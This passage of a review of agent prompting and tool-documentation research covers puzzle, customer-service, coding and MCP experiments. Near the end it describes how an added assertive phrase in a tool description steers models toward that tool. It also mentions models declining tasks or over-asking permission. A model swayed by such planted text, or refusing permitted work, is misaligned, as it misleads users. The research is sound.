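The result for synonyms also suggests copying. The examples called a cabinet a "cupboard", while the game used "cabinet", so a model that copied the word from the examples would issue a command that the game rejects. *Skill-as-Pseudocode* (2026) addresses this kind of error by rewriting prose instructions for ALFWorld as structured pseudocode with exact command templates, such as "heat {obj} with {appliance}". GPT-4o-mini earned a higher reward and used fewer tokens with these than with a retrieval baseline. Here too, the templates add information, because they give the agent the words that the game accepts.

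### The 8-puzzle

More recent models still struggled with a small planning problem when they could not run code. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested models on the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the aim is to put the tiles in order. They drew 50 random puzzles, ten from each of five levels of difficulty, and gave each model one attempt per puzzle under three prompts.

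The basic prompt contained the rules and a request for only the list of moves. The chain-of-thought prompt added three solved puzzles that showed the board after every move. The search prompt included the same three puzzles with more detailed solutions. Before each move, these solutions listed the tiles that could slide and the total distance between the tiles and their proper places after each possible slide. The next move was usually the one with the smallest total.

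GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of the puzzles with the basic prompt, 22% with the chain-of-thought prompt and 30% with the search prompt. GPT-5-mini also solved 8% with the basic prompt but fewer with both longer prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle with the basic prompt and none with the others, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none with any prompt. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that structured prompts helped GPT-5-Thinking but made GPT-5-mini and Gemini perform worse.

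The gain for GPT-5-Thinking is about eleven puzzles out of 50, which is unlikely to be chance. The evidence of harm is much weaker. GPT-5-mini solved four puzzles with the basic prompt and at least one with each of the others, so its score fell by at most three, and Gemini's fell by one. GPT-5-mini clearly failed differently with the longer prompts, much more often declining to give a solution or asking for clarification.

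The cause of GPT-5-Thinking's improvement is also unclear. The basic prompt lacked examples, but it also forbade the model to write intermediate boards in its reply, while the other two prompts encouraged it to. The search prompt differs from the chain-of-thought prompt mainly in its procedure, and GPT-5-Thinking solved only four more puzzles with it. One worked example in the search prompt also wrongly lists tile 6 as a possible move when that tile is not next to the gap. Illegal moves were a major cause of failure in this experiment, yet GPT-5-Thinking did best with this flawed prompt.

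Schepanowski and Ling then gave the models up to three more attempts at each failed puzzle, starting from the last valid position. GPT-5-Thinking reached a success rate of 68% when given the search prompt, an explanation of the previous error, and the length of the shortest solution. It took an average of 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens per solved puzzle. Gemini and GPT-5-mini peaked at 18%, and both could reach that rate by continuing without any explanation.

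In a final test, a program listed the legal moves and the model picked one at a time. No model solved a single puzzle, and most ended up returning to an earlier position. The researchers see this as a failure of planning, since the models no longer had to work out which moves were legal. But the test also left the model with no record of earlier positions and no room to write out a plan, because each request contained only the current board and the previous move, and the model had to reply with a single number.

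### Customer-service agents and the "think" tool

Most developers ask agents to follow a company's rules while dealing with a customer, not to solve puzzles. τ-bench, a benchmark from 2024, simulates this work. A second language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy and tools that read and change a database of retail orders or airline bookings. Some rules appear only in the policy. For instance, the airline's cancellation tool does not check whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, so the agent must check before calling it. As *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains, the agent succeeds in these two domains if the database ends in the right state and the customer has received all the necessary information.

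Scores on τ-bench are noisy. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) reviewed conversations by hand and found that the simulated customer made an error that ruined the task in 13% of airline conversations and 12% of retail ones. The benchmark's maintainers have since made more than 75 fixes to tasks in these domains, according to *MAD-OPD* (2026), so older scores are not directly comparable with new ones.

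In March 2025, Anthropic used τ-bench to test a "think" tool, which gives a model a place to reason between actions, for example after it has read a customer's booking. The model calls the tool with a thought, and the software only adds the thought to the log. According to the description given to the model, which Willison (2025) reproduces in *The "think" tool*, the tool "will not obtain new information or change the database".

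Anthropic compared four set-ups of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the airline tasks. The model succeeded in 37.0% of attempts with neither the "think" tool nor extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons before replying. Either one alone gave a similar, moderate improvement. With the tool and a prompt written for the airline domain, the success rate was 57.0%. On the retail tasks, whose policy is easier to follow, the tool alone raised the success rate from 78.3% to 81.2%.

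The airline prompt gave examples of how to reason about customers' requests. The model already had the policy in every set-up, so the prompt mainly added a procedure for applying it. Based on this experiment, Anthropic advises developers to show the model how to break complex instructions into steps, handle common situations with decision trees, and check that it has all the information it needs.

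Anthropic did not test the prompt without the tool, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 20-point gain came from that procedure. The model might have used the same advice nearly as well in ordinary text or during extended thinking. The airline domain has only 50 tasks, and Anthropic reports no test of the prompt on held-out tasks. The company has since added a note recommending extended thinking over the tool in most cases.

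Anthropic observed that long or complex instructions for using the tool worked better in the system prompt than in the tool's description. It gives no figures for this, but the observation suggests that where guidance is placed can matter even when its content stays the same.

### A policy as a manual, a workflow or a program

Barres and colleagues extended τ-bench into τ²-bench, which adds a telecom domain where the customer also has tools. The agent may need to talk the customer through steps on a simulated phone, such as turning off airplane mode. The researchers wrote two versions of the troubleshooting policy. The original is a manual, organised by topic, that explains possible faults and how to check and fix each one. The alternative sets out the workflow for each type of problem in more detail.

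The workflow version slightly improved the success rates of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both when they guided a customer and when they controlled all the tools themselves. It lowered success rates when the models had already been given the correct sequence of tool calls. Barres and colleagues suggest that a second description of the procedure confused models that already had the answer. Changing the policy version had a much smaller effect than making the models work through a customer. GPT-4.1 scored 18 points lower with a customer than when acting alone, and o4-mini scored 25 points lower.

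The workflow in this comparison partly added a procedure and partly restated one. The manual already contained the checks, the fixes and some of the order, such as the rule that mobile data requires cellular service. The workflow made the order explicit, but it is unclear how much else it added, because the paper's appendix prints nearly identical text for the two versions, followed by a decision graph for each type of problem. If the graphs were the main addition, the workflow mostly restated the manual, and it brought only a slight gain.

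*Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect, from tests of six models on 125 banking tasks. In 86 of the tasks, the correct response was to refuse the request. The models received the bank's procedures as prose, as pseudocode in the prompt, or as the same pseudocode with separate software that showed only the current part. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 70.4% with prose to 86.4% with pseudocode, and GPT-4o-mini rose from 60.8% to 75.2%. The other four models showed no significant change, and Qwen3.7-Plus scored 85.6% with both prose and pseudocode.

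The researchers generated the pseudocode and the prose from the same formal rules, but the pseudocode contained more. It included instructions for verifying each rule and put the necessary logins before the checks that depended on them, while the prose had lost some of this structure. Yu and colleagues also measured the effect of the code format separately. It lowered one weak model's score by 12.8 points when the structural labels were in Chinese, as in the main experiment, and by a statistically insignificant 5.6 points when they were in English. For that model at least, the improvement must have come from the added content.

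Showing the procedure one part at a time raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score further, to 92.8%, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 75.2% to 48.8% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 68.8% to 54.4%. The software required the model to report when it started and finished each part, which weaker models did not do reliably. For the strong models, most of the improvement in refusals remained when the whole program stayed in the prompt with the current part placed first. Much of the benefit therefore came from drawing attention to the current step rather than from shortening the text.

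*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) does more than reword instructions. It turns a customer-service policy into a workflow graph, which a separate verifier uses to track the customer's open requests and list the remaining steps for the agent. Compliance improves because the system has changed so that the agent no longer has to find its own place in the procedure.

### One rule in four phrasings

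*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of wording in multi-step work. It tested coding agents, which read standing instructions from a file in the software project. For 86 programming tasks, the researchers added a rule to the end of this file requiring the agent to put the comment "# @tracked" directly below the first line of every Python function it added or changed. They phrased the rule as a direct instruction, as an instruction with a reason, as a conditional ("If you add or modify a Python function...") and as a prohibition ("Never add or modify a Python function without..."). They ran each version three times per task and measured the share of sessions in which every relevant function had the comment.

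| Model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Sonnet 5 followed the direct instruction in more than four times as many sessions as the prohibition, although both require the same thing. This 54-point gap is far larger than the effects of paraphrasing exam questions. Phrasing may affect compliance more here because the rule is a side requirement that the agent has to remember while it fixes a program, whereas an exam question is the model's whole task.

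The conditional did worse than both the direct instruction and the version with a reason in the three combinations of model and software where phrasing had a significant effect. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional is easier to overlook because the agent must first judge whether the condition applies. But they tested only one sentence of each type, and the conditional refers to "a Python function", while the other two refer to "every Python function". An agent that marked one function and missed the next would fail the test, so the word "every" may account for some of the gap.

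No phrasing was best for every model. Giving a reason for the rule did not change Opus 5's compliance, lowered Sonnet 5's by 22 points and tripled gpt-oss-120b's, although gpt-oss-120b still ignored the rule in most sessions. The study measured only whether the agents followed the rule, so it does not show whether any phrasing made them better at the programming tasks.

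## Surveys of tool documentation and reports from developers

Developers who connect an agent to someone else's MCP server usually use its tool descriptions unchanged. Several teams have surveyed those descriptions and found much missing, but their figures depend heavily on what each team counted as a defect. Companies that build agents have reported large gains from better text, and their advice on what to write has changed along with their models.

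### Scoring 856 tools against a rubric

Hasan and colleagues collected 856 tools from 103 MCP servers that four earlier benchmark studies had used. Companies such as GitHub, PayPal and Microsoft maintained 23 of the servers, and the open-source community maintained the other 80. To decide what a good tool description contains, the researchers started from Anthropic's documentation and used an AI research agent to find 15 more sources, including tutorials, blog posts and Reddit discussions. They identified six components from all these sources.

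Three small models from different companies then scored every description from 1 to 5 on each component. For a tool's purpose, a 3 meant a basic explanation without details of behaviour or output, and a 2 meant a vague or incomplete one. An average below 3 counted as a defect.

| Defect | What the description lacks | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated limitations | Constraints and cases where the tool fails | 89.8% |
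| Missing usage guidelines | When and how to use the tool | 89.3% |
| Opaque parameters | What each parameter means | 84.3% |
| Underspecified or incomplete | Enough detail, normally three or four sentences | 79.1% |
| Exemplar issues | Useful examples | 77.9% |
| Unclear purpose | What the tool does | 56.0% |

Of the tool descriptions, 97.1% had at least one defect, partly because a description had to pass every criterion to count as free of defects. The criterion for purpose was met by 44.0% of descriptions, and only 10.4% met the criteria for both purpose and usage guidelines. Official servers did not score significantly better than community ones, but the comparison included only 23 official servers and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

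The rubric is open to dispute. The most common defect under it is a failure to state limitations, yet only two of the 15 additional sources recommend stating them, and some simple tools have few limitations worth mentioning. The threshold is also strict. Two models gave the Airbnb search tool a 3 for its purpose and the third gave it a 2, so it counts among the 56% with an unclear purpose even though two of the three judges found it acceptable. The three models agreed fairly well, which shows that they applied the rubric similarly but not that the rubric identifies text that causes errors.

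### Other surveys, other yardsticks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, studied a far larger collection of 10,831 servers, which they gathered from GitHub and four MCP directories in March 2025. They extracted the tools' descriptions and code, then used GPT-4o-mini to compare the two, list the problems it found and group similar ones, which produced 18 types of defect.

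Wang and colleagues had the code, so they could look for false statements as well as gaps. They counted 3,449 cases in which the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning and 572 in which it described behaviour that the code lacked. They also counted 3,093 cases in which the description omitted what the tool returns and 2,904 in which it contained irrelevant detail. They report no human check of these labels, so the counts are one small model's estimates.

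The paper's main figure is that 73% of servers have repeated tool names (7,894 cases). This percentage is hard to interpret because the paper describes what it counts as servers in some places and as tools or cases in others. Its breakdown by programming language also shows recognisable tool code in only about 8,400 of the servers.

*Tool-space interference in the MCP era* gives a much lower figure for repeated names. Microsoft's researchers removed duplicates, launched 1,470 servers and found that 775 of 12,643 tools (6%) shared a name with another tool. The most common name, "search", appeared on 32 servers. Wang and colleagues' collection was seven times as large, so it will contain more coincidences, and they may also have counted names that only overlap in meaning. A repeated name causes trouble only when an agent connects to more than one server that uses it.

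The two studies of descriptions also differ on how often guidance about when to use a tool falls short. Hasan and colleagues found it inadequate in 89.3% of tools, while Wang and colleagues found it missing or confusing in at most 42% of servers. One likely reason is that Hasan's judges had to score every component of every description, while GPT-4o-mini, the model used in Wang's study, listed only the problems it found.

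Microsoft's team also had GPT-4.1 write a test plan for each server and call its tools. GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of the 5,983 results that the servers had not marked as errors described an error in their text. Some messages were useless to an agent, such as "Please retry with 0 or fewer IDs." Many popular servers require a login that the testers did not have, so the share of errors is probably higher than in ordinary use.

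*DOCSCHISEL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records which kinds of information tool documentation contains, without judging its quality. Three researchers read the documentation for 24,955 tools in 14 datasets that developers use to train and test agents, and identified 17 kinds of information. All 14 datasets include the tool's name and a description of its function, and 13 include parameter names and types. Only five describe the values a tool returns, four give usage examples, two give advice on usage, and two give conditions for calling the tool. These counts treat all datasets equally, although one has 16,464 tools and another has 13. Researchers therefore often test agents with documentation that has the same gaps as the text on public servers.

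### Low scores and performance

None of these counts shows that agents perform worse with the text in question. Hasan and colleagues give the description of a tool named read_mail, "Retrieves the content of a specific email," as an example of a poor one. If the schema requires an email identifier, a model may need nothing more. The researchers themselves note that parameter explanations can repeat the schema.

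Extra information can also lower success rates. When Lu and colleagues removed the labels that mark parameters as optional, success rates fell with GPT-4o and GLM-5 but rose by 7.5 points with Claude Haiku 4.5. Hasan and colleagues' repairs raised every component's score to near the top of the scale, but success rates fell in some of their tests.

If the labels are broadly right, the 3,449 wrong parameter meanings are probably more harmful than most of the missing examples and limitations. A model can still use a parameter's name and type when the description leaves out its meaning, but a wrong meaning may lead it to fill in an incorrect value. A rubric that rewards detail could even give a description with this kind of error a high score, because judges that see only the text cannot check it against the code.

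### What developers say happened

In *Writing effective tools for agents*, Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 3.5 achieved the best results of its time on SWE-bench Verified after "precise refinements to tool descriptions". This benchmark has 500 real software issues that an agent must fix. The company says the refinements greatly reduced errors, but it does not give the edits or the earlier score, so readers cannot tell how much of the result came from the descriptions and how much from the model.

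The same article gives a second, smaller example that is easier to believe. When Anthropic launched its web search tool, Claude kept adding "2025" to queries that did not need it, which biased the results. Anthropic corrected this by improving the tool's description. The fault was specific and countable in the logs, so it is plausible that the new description fixed it. Anthropic does not quote the new wording, though, and may have added an instruction rather than clarified an existing one.

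Anthropic also compared tool names that start with the service's name, such as asana_search, with names that end with it, such as search_asana. The position had "non-trivial effects" that varied between models. This is close to a test of wording alone, since both names contain the same information, but Anthropic gives no figures.

The largest reported gain measured for the documentation text itself comes from adding usage examples. In *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, Anthropic reports that examples raised accuracy "on complex parameter handling" from 72% to 90%. It illustrates this with a tool that creates support tickets. The tool's schema defines the due date as a string without specifying a format, and allows contact details without specifying when to include them. Three sample calls show a date written as 2024-11-06, a user identifier in the form USR-12345,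 and contact details on a critical bug but not on a routine request.

A developer could state most of these conventions in three sentences, but Anthropic does not report comparing examples with that alternative. The 18-point difference therefore shows that the missing conventions mattered, but not whether examples are the best way to convey them.

### Loading descriptions on demand

The same announcement describes a tool search feature that shows the model fewer tool descriptions without changing their wording. Anthropic gives the example of five servers with 58 tools, whose documentation takes up about 55,000 tokens before the user has asked anything. With tool search, the developer marks most tools for later loading. The model starts with a search tool, which takes up about 500 tokens, and any tools the developer keeps loaded. To work with GitHub, the model searches for "github", and the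 software adds the full documentation of the three to five best matches to the prompt.

In Anthropic's tests with large tool collections, this raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 gained far fewer points, but it started with fewer errors. Errors fell by about half for Opus 4 and by about 40% for Opus 4.5, so the benefit shrank less when measured by errors removed than by points gained.

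The feature shortens the prompt, removes similar tools that the model might confuse, and adds a search in which the model must first describe what it needs. Any of these changes could account for the gain. Microsoft's survey suggests that the feature would bring little benefit with many single servers, because most of those it catalogued had four or fewer tools. However, the largest had 256, and an agent connected to several servers can accumulate dozens. Anthropic expects less benefit when there are fewer than ten tools or when every session uses all of them.

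When tools are loaded on demand, their descriptions also affect whether the model finds them. The search matches the model's query against names and descriptions, so a tool described only as "Execute order query" may never come up when the model looks for a customer's purchases. Anthropic recommends listing what the tool can search by and what it returns. A vague description that did little harm in a short list could keep the model from finding the tool in a long one, though Anthropic has not published a measurement of this.

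### How the prompting guides have changed

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide to its 2025 model, recommends giving every agent three reminders: to keep going until the problem is solved, to look things up with its tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each tool call and reflect afterwards. OpenAI says these reminders raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified by "close to 20%", but does not say whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. If the final score was the 55% that GPT-4.1 eventually reached, the starting score was about 35% in the first case and about 46% in the second.

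The reminders change what the model does, as a request for step-by-step reasoning does. OpenAI says they turn the model from a chatbot into a more "eager" agent, and it attributes a 4% gain to explicit planning.

Passing tool documentation through the dedicated field in OpenAI's interface, instead of pasting it into the system prompt, added a further 2%. This changed the placement and format of the text more than its content, and OpenAI attributes the gain to having trained the model on that field. On 500 tasks, two points are ten tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce between two runs.

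OpenAI's later guides reverse much of the advice in its GPT-4.1 guide. For long prompts, the GPT-4.1 guide recommends putting the instructions both before and after the documents, whereas *Using GPT-5.6* recommends stating each instruction once and warns that repeating a rule such as "ask first" can make the model seek approval for safe, expected actions. The sample prompt for GPT-4.1 sets out an eight-step procedure for fixing software, but the *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to describe the desired outcome and let the model choose how to reach it, because older prompts "often over-specify the process".

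OpenAI supports the shorter style with figures from a sample of internal coding-agent runs, in which leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut total tokens by 41–66%. The company calls these ranges "directional" and tells developers to test the change on their own tasks.

Anthropic has also cut back its instructions for newer models. Its guide to Claude 4 suggested telling the model to reflect carefully on the quality of each tool result. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic removed more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. Those evaluations might not reveal a loss in other things that a system prompt controls, such as tone or when to ask permission.

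Some older advice has returned. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which covers GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models, again includes a prompt to persist until the task is complete, because Astra is more likely than its predecessors to stop and ask a question. The advice on testing has reversed. The GPT-4.1 prompt calls insufficient testing the "NUMBER ONE failure mode" and includes instructions to test many times, while the GPT-6 guide offers a prompt that discourages tests for small, reversible changes, because Astra tends to test more than a small task requires.

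These reversals suggest that much prompting advice corrects for the tendencies of a particular model and stops applying when those tendencies change. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, accordingly puts its model-specific guidance first. Developers of MCP servers cannot tailor their tools to each model because, as Microsoft points out, a server presents the same tools to every client and has no information about which model will use them.

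The change also affects how to read the surveys. In their rubric, Hasan and colleagues expect at least three or four sentences per tool. Their example of a good description ends with ten instructions, including "Ignore irrelevant information" and "Iterate until satisfied". A developer following OpenAI's current advice to keep descriptions "concise and precise" would probably delete several of them.

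Advice to supply facts the model cannot work out for itself has lasted better. In its GPT-5.6 guide, OpenAI still asks developers for domain context, hard constraints and criteria for success. When a model writes code that calls tools, OpenAI recommends that the tool descriptions cover the fields and types each tool returns and how it reports errors. Anthropic gives similar advice on return formats. Wang and colleagues found return values among the items most often missing, and nine of the 14 datasets in Lu and colleagues' study do not describe them.

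### What the companies leave out

Anthropic does not say how many tasks it used to measure the rise from 72% to 90%. A 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about 3 to 33 points with 50 tasks in each condition, and from about 13 to 23 points with 500. The figures for on-demand loading and for leaner prompts also lack task counts, and none of the companies reports how often it repeated a run or how much scores vary when the text stays the same.

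Most of the reports also lack controls that would isolate the effect of each change. OpenAI gives a combined figure for its three reminders and a separate figure only for planning. Its leaner configurations may have dropped instructions, examples and detail from tool descriptions at the same time. Anthropic used held-out tasks when Claude revised the company's internal Slack and Asana tools, which guards against text that suits only the tasks used to write it. But Claude revised the tools' code as well as their descriptions.

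Developers' reports almost never include failed attempts. A company that tries twenty rewrites and publishes the best will report a gain even if none of them has any real effect. The figures for usage examples and tool search come from an announcement of new features. OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6 describes a better test, in which developers start from a prompt that works, remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerun the same evaluation after each removal.

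## Experiments that plant one defect in a tool's documentation

Most companies that report gains from better documentation changed several things at once. Researchers can better isolate the effect of documentation by keeping the model, the tool and the tasks fixed and changing one detail of the documentation. Some have removed a fact that the agent needs or replaced it with a false one. Others have added a phrase with no useful content.

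### Twenty tools with one missing fact each

Huang (2026), in *SPRING-5*, applies this design to 20 simulated tools and 344 tasks. Each tool has two hand-written descriptions. The honest one states an unusual rule the tool follows, and the degraded one omits or obscures it. The tool's code and parameters stay the same. One tool, for example, searches documents by region but rejects any region the caller has no right to search. Its degraded description reads only "Search the regional document index for a region."

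For nine of the tools, the missing fact is about what the result means, so the agent may receive a valid number that is the answer to a different question. For the others, it is about how parameters depend on one another, how to write a value, or a limit on the tool's use. Because the honest description always contains information that the degraded one lacks, the comparison measures the value of that information, not of better phrasing.

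Huang tested two models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, Luna at low reasoning effort and Sol at medium, and allowed 25 tool calls per task. Half of the tasks provided material for the automatic rewriting methods that the benchmark was designed to compare, and the other half were held out for scoring.

### What the cost index measures

Huang mainly scores cost. Every task has an ideal number of calls, which is the number a correct solver needs. The cost index is the number of calls charged divided by the ideal number, so a perfect agent scores 1. A correct answer costs the calls that the agent actually made, while a wrong answer costs the full budget of 25, even if the agent made only one call. "Gap closed" is the share of the distance between the degraded description's index and 1 that a better description recovers:

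gap closed = (index with degraded text − index with new text) / (index with degraded text − 1)

An invented example with four tasks shows how this works.

| Task | Ideal calls | Degraded description | Charge | Honest description | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Correct after 1 call | 1 | Correct after 1 call | 1 |
| B | 1 | Correct after 3 calls | 3 | Correct after 1 call | 1 |
| C | 1 | Wrong after 1 call | 25 | Correct after 1 call | 1 |
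| D | 1 | Wrong after 4 calls | 25 | Correct after 2 calls | 2 |
| Total | 4 | | 54 | | 5 |

The index is 54/4 = 13.5 with the degraded description and 5/4 = 1.25 with the honest one. The honest description closes (13.5 − 1.25) / (13.5 − 1) = 98% of the gap between 13.5 and 1.

Luna's real results were very similar. Its index with the degraded descriptions ranged from 13.3 to 13.8 across runs, and the honest descriptions closed 98% to 99% of the gap. In one run, the index fell from 13.35 to 1.20.

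With the degraded text, penalties for wrong answers make up well over 90% of the total, so the index mostly reflects how many tasks the agent completed. An index of 13 therefore does not mean that Luna made 13 times as many calls as it needed. Luna gave a wrong answer in 1,597 of 2,644 sessions (60%) with the degraded descriptions. An index of 1.20 is possible only if at most one or two answers in every hundred are wrong. Huang defends the flat penalty by arguing that counting only actual calls would favour an agent that gives up early over one that finishes a hard task.

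The saving in calls alone was much smaller. On the 60 tasks that Luna solved at least once under every method in the comparison, it averaged 1.43 calls per correct answer with the degraded descriptions and 1.02 with the honest ones, a saving of 29%. The missing fact did the least harm on these tasks, since Luna could solve them without it. The main benefit of the honest descriptions was that Luna got the right answer far more often.

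### Wrong answers with no error

Silent failures, which had no rejected call, refusal or retry, made up 54% of Luna's wrong answers (857) and 50% of Sol's. A developer who searched the logs for errors would have missed about half of the wrong answers.

It is hard to predict which defects will be silent. Huang expected 13 of the tools to fail silently, but six of them often produced rejections or refusals, and four of the other tools failed silently.

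Visible errors can also be hard to recover from. Two of the tools are identical except for the message they return when they reject a request. Luna's index was 11.6 when the message included a way to proceed and 25.0 when it did not. The highest possible index is 25, so Luna in effect failed every task with the less helpful message.

Agents can sometimes notice a wrong result that arrives without an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes 1,920 trials in which researchers planted faults in what tools returned, not in their documentation. Six models noticed a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool gave an error message, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without any fault, so some apparent detections may have been false alarms.

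### False facts and missing ones

A false statement in the documentation can cause silent failures in real services too. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) changed the name of one filter in the documentation of nine public research databases and asked agents to count the records that met certain conditions. Many such databases ignore a filter they do not recognise and return a count without applying it. With no added safeguard, 89.8% of the agents' answers were wrong.

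False information may do more harm than missing information. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* compares several edits to tool documentation. When the documentation gave the wrong parameter types, GPT-3.5-Turbo filled in values that did not fit the task in 46% of cases. The rate was 28% when the parameters had descriptions from unrelated tools and 19% when they had no descriptions. Removing the descriptions did no visible harm, since changing their order gave a rate of 21%. Without descriptions, the model, which is several generations old, could probably still rely on the parameters' names and types.

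*RubricRefine* (2026) reports far more damage from missing text. When researchers cut off the last quarter, half or three quarters of every tool description but kept the parameter names, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 71% to between 35% and 38%. The narrow range suggests that losing the last quarter caused most of the drop, perhaps because these descriptions ended with details that the model could not guess. A sentence matters more when the model cannot work out its content from the rest of the documentation.

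### The "#" in an order number

Huang also removed a sentence from documentation that other people had written. In the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, order numbers begin with "#". The description of the order-lookup tool includes a warning to "Be careful" about this symbol, along with an example. With the original description, the agent solved the lookup tasks in the ideal number of calls. After Huang deleted the warning and the example, it used 17.4 times as many.

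The same penalty for wrong answers inflates this figure. If each task needed one call, an index of 17.4 would mean about two thirds of the answers were wrong. That is still a very large effect for one short warning, which the tool's maintainers had thought worth including.

Huang grouped the retail environment's tasks around seven tools and removed clarifications that the maintainers had written, but performance fell for only one of the tools. A developer reading the documentation would have struggled to tell which clarification mattered.

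### An accurate rewrite that attracted the wrong calls

In most of Huang's tests, the agent had only one tool. Huang also tested whether the results held when the agent had four or nine others. The index with the degraded descriptions hardly changed, and the agent never called any of the added tools in 2,064 sessions with either the degraded or the honest text.

Some calls went to the wrong tool after a model rewrote the descriptions. The new description of the regional search tool correctly supplied the missing rule by stating that the region "must be entitled for the current principal" and that the tool rejects requests for unauthorised regions. But the agent sometimes called capability_probe, a very similar tool in the same collection, instead. Across four sets of results, 27 of 1,612 calls went to the wrong tool, and all 27 involved this pair.

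Huang attributes the mistake to the new vocabulary about permissions, which made the description sound more like the neighbouring tool's. This is plausible, but Huang did not test a version that stated the rule in other words. The effect was small, but most of the tools had deliberately unrelated purposes. A company's real tools often overlap, so a developer who improves one description should also check that agents still choose the other tools correctly.

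### Which qualities make a model choose a tool

In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang and colleagues surveyed the descriptions on 10,831 servers and tested how descriptions affect a model's choice of tool. For ten servers, they left the code unchanged and had a language model write descriptions that were good or poor in one respect. GPT-4o-mini then chose a tool for each of 1,000 requests, which ranged from "Read file." to detailed instructions with a full file path.

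| Quality of the description | Chosen when good | Chosen when poor | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality (purpose and when to use the tool) | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 |

The rates are low, probably because the variants competed with one another for each request. The eight rates add up to 89%. A clear statement of purpose helped most with the vaguest requests, where it made a difference of 14.2 points. The effect of completeness rose from 3.6 points to 8.3 as requests grew more detailed.

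This experiment isolates each change less well than Huang's because every variant was a newly written description. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adding a missing parameter explanation, for instance, may improve accuracy as well as completeness. The variants all ran the same code, so the model could complete the task with any of them. The results show which descriptions GPT-4o-mini preferred, but not whether it used the tools better.

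In a second test, Wang and colleagues rewrote the description of one server in each of ten groups. Each group had five real servers that did the same job. The model chose the rewritten server 72% of the time. They compare this with the 20% expected from random choice, not with the same server's share before the rewrite, so the rewritten servers may already have had some of this advantage. If all five developers in a group improved their descriptions equally, their shares would probably return to about where they began.

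### A phrase that carries no information

Unsupported praise in a tool's description also affects which tool a model calls. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, later published as *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, using tasks from a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right function with the right inputs. They gave the model two copies of the same tool, with names that differed only in the number at the end. They then added to one copy's description the claim that the tool was "the most effective function for this purpose and should be called whenever possible".

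The order of the tools strongly affects which one a model uses in such a test. When both descriptions were the same, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, so Faghih and colleagues ran every case in both orders. With the added phrase, GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the ratio was 7.8 to 1.

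The phrase combines a claim that the function is the most effective with an instruction to call it whenever possible, and each part increased use of the edited tool on its own. With only the claim, which was false because the two tools were identical, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool 4.4 times as often as the original. With only the instruction, it used the edited tool 3.0 times as often, though it may simply have been following the instruction.

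Adding a usage example, which does contain information, affected GPT-4.1 much less, producing a ratio of 1.13 to 1. Rewriting the description in a professional tone had about the same effect (1.11 to 1). The full assertive phrase worked on all ten models that Faghih and colleagues tested. It had the strongest effect on o4-mini, a reasoning model, which never correctly used the original tool when the edited one was available.

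None of this made the models better at the tasks. GPT-4.1 called at least one of the two tools correctly in 78.9% of cases with the phrase and in 81.0% when the descriptions were identical. A developer who measured only how often agents used the tool would see a large improvement that didn't benefit users.

*BiasBusters* (2025) reports that promotional wording had little consistent influence on how models chose among equivalent services. That analysis examined wording already in the services' descriptions, which is probably milder than a command to call the tool whenever possible. *BiasBusters* also reports, as Faghih and colleagues do, that changing a description can shift a model's choice considerably.

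### When facts outweigh wording and position

Models may rely on praise and position mainly when nothing else separates the tools. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five models on pairs of tools that could both send an email. When one tool also accepted a copy recipient, the models chose it about half the time (45% to 63%) if the user had not asked to copy anyone. When the user had asked, all five chose it every time, even if it was listed second.

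They also found that renaming a parameter can change which tool the models choose. Renaming the recipient field from "to" to "recipient_id" reduced the share of cases in which the models chose that tool to between 1% and 10%. With "receiver", the share stayed between 35% and 51%. The likely reason is that "recipient_id" suggests an internal identifier, while the user had supplied an email address. The drop disappeared when both tools had the same written explanation of the field.

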